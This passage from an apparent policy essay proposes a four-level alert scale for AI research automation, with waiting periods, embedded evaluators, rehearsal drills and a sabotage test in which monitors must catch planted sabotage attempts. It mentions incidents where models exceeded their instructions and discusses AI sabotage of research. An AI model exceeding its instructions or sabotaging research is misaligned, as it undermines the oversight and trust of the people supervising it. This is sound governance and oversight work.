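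METR and Redwood Research had investigated the Hugging Face incident by late August. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. Two months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions, the same kind of fault, though OpenAI also had other reasons to cancel it. But companies kept releasing models quickly, and no binding limit on the pace of development followed. Americans' concern about the pace of AI was already high in February and was about the same in late September.

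Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which an indicator can measure. The incident made the danger concrete, and the measurements suggested how quickly it was growing. Since nobody can choose when an incident happens, a designer would do better to prepare responses that either an incident or an indicator reading can trigger.

### A four-level scale for AI research automation

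Suppose an independent office takes two readings at each leading company. One is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, as the office's evaluators define it. The other is the acceleration factor, measured from a fixed base period. A company reaches a level when both readings reach the thresholds for that level. The numbers are invented, and the office would first have to agree on real ones with sceptics.

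| Level | Evidence | Who declares it | First actions | Costlier actions later | Standing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI assists | Either reading below Level 2 | Nobody: this is the default | Quarterly readings; plans for Levels 2 to 4 | None | – |
| 2. AI does substantial work | Share 20%, factor 1.5 | The office's director, on one evaluator's readings | Monthly readings; evaluators inside the company; a 14-day wait before a new model works on its successor | A 60-day wait | Readings stay below the thresholds for six months |
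| 3. AI does most of the work | Share 50%, factor 2 | The director, once a second evaluator agrees | Evaluators check each new model before staff use it | A 90-day wait; the next large training run postponed | As Level 2, or monitors pass a sabotage test |
| 4. Research outruns supervision | Share 90%, factor 4, or evaluators can no longer check the work | The director, at once; a second evaluator must agree within 14 days | Chosen research projects paused for 14 days | No training of more capable models | Monitors pass the test twice, a month apart |

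The director sets the level, but a minister decides whether to take the costlier actions. After a serious incident, the director could also raise the level by one for 30 days, but could take only the first actions during that time.

Anthropic would have been at Level 2 in autumn 2026. AI completed 26 percent of the company's research work in August with only high-level supervision, and METR put the company's acceleration factor at about 2. Anthropic has since voluntarily adopted both the evaluators and the 14-day wait, and a rule would extend them to its rivals.

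The gap between Levels 3 and 4 may be short. In the earlier scenario, where full automation makes research ten times faster within seventeen months, research goes from twice to four times its starting pace in less than five months. A legislature would therefore need to pass a law granting the Level 4 powers while the company was still at Level 2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly argues that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

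Small first steps also reduce solution aversion, because they give a company less reason to dispute the reading. Suppose it can spend $10 million on lawyers and commissioned studies for a one-in-ten chance of overturning a reading. If the reading would cost it $5 billion, the challenge is worth $500 million on average. If the first actions would cost $20 million, the challenge is worth only $2 million, and the company does better to comply. It may still dispute Level 2 to keep Level 4 further away, but small steps would spare the people assessing models much of the pressure that Karnofsky described.

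### Standing down

Volcanoes go quiet again, but AI is unlikely to start doing less research. If the office could lower the alert only when the readings fell, Levels 3 and 4 might never end, and people would stop taking them seriously, as some residents did during Pinatubo's long alert of 1992. The scale therefore also lets the office lower the alert if a company shows that its supervision has caught up. The milestone in OpenAI's common limits follows the same idea.

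The sabotage test makes that milestone measurable. Evaluators secretly plant 100 attempts at sabotage in the AI's research, and the company's monitors must catch them all. Stein-Perlman's objection that nobody knows how to get strong evidence of safety still applies. Monitors that miss 3 percent of attempts would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. Real sabotage may also look nothing like the planted kind. Each pass should therefore lower the alert by only one level.

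The costlier actions should also expire after 90 days unless the minister renews them and publishes the reasons. The 1976 swine flu programme had no date on which anyone had to reconsider it. With an expiry date, whoever wanted to continue a costly measure in Karnofsky's grey zone would have to justify it, while the cheap measures could stay in force. Some people who think the danger is extreme would want the opposite default at Level 4. The legislature should make that political choice before the alert.

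### Rehearsals

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends war games, and several groups already run them. They are useful for learning what leaders would want in a crisis, but an office also needs drills to test whether its procedure works. In a drill, the office could send the director an invented reading, clearly marked as an exercise, without advance notice. The director would have 24 hours to set a level, and the minister another 24 to choose the actions. Each company would then pause one small research project for an hour and restart it. This would disrupt little work and show whether the people with the authority to stop a project know how.

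The office should publish how long each step of a drill took. A drill before the flood could have exposed the kind of problem that delayed Valencia's first flood alert by more than two hours. Some drills should include planned problems, such as an unreachable director, two evaluators who disagree, or a company that disputes the reading. In other drills, officials should practise lowering the alert, which they may find harder than raising it because they will take the blame if they lower it too soon.

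If rehearsals raised the success rate of each step (interpreting a signal, announcing it and acting on it) from 80 to 90 percent, a true signal would lead to action about 73 percent of the time instead of 51 percent, without any improvement in the indicator.
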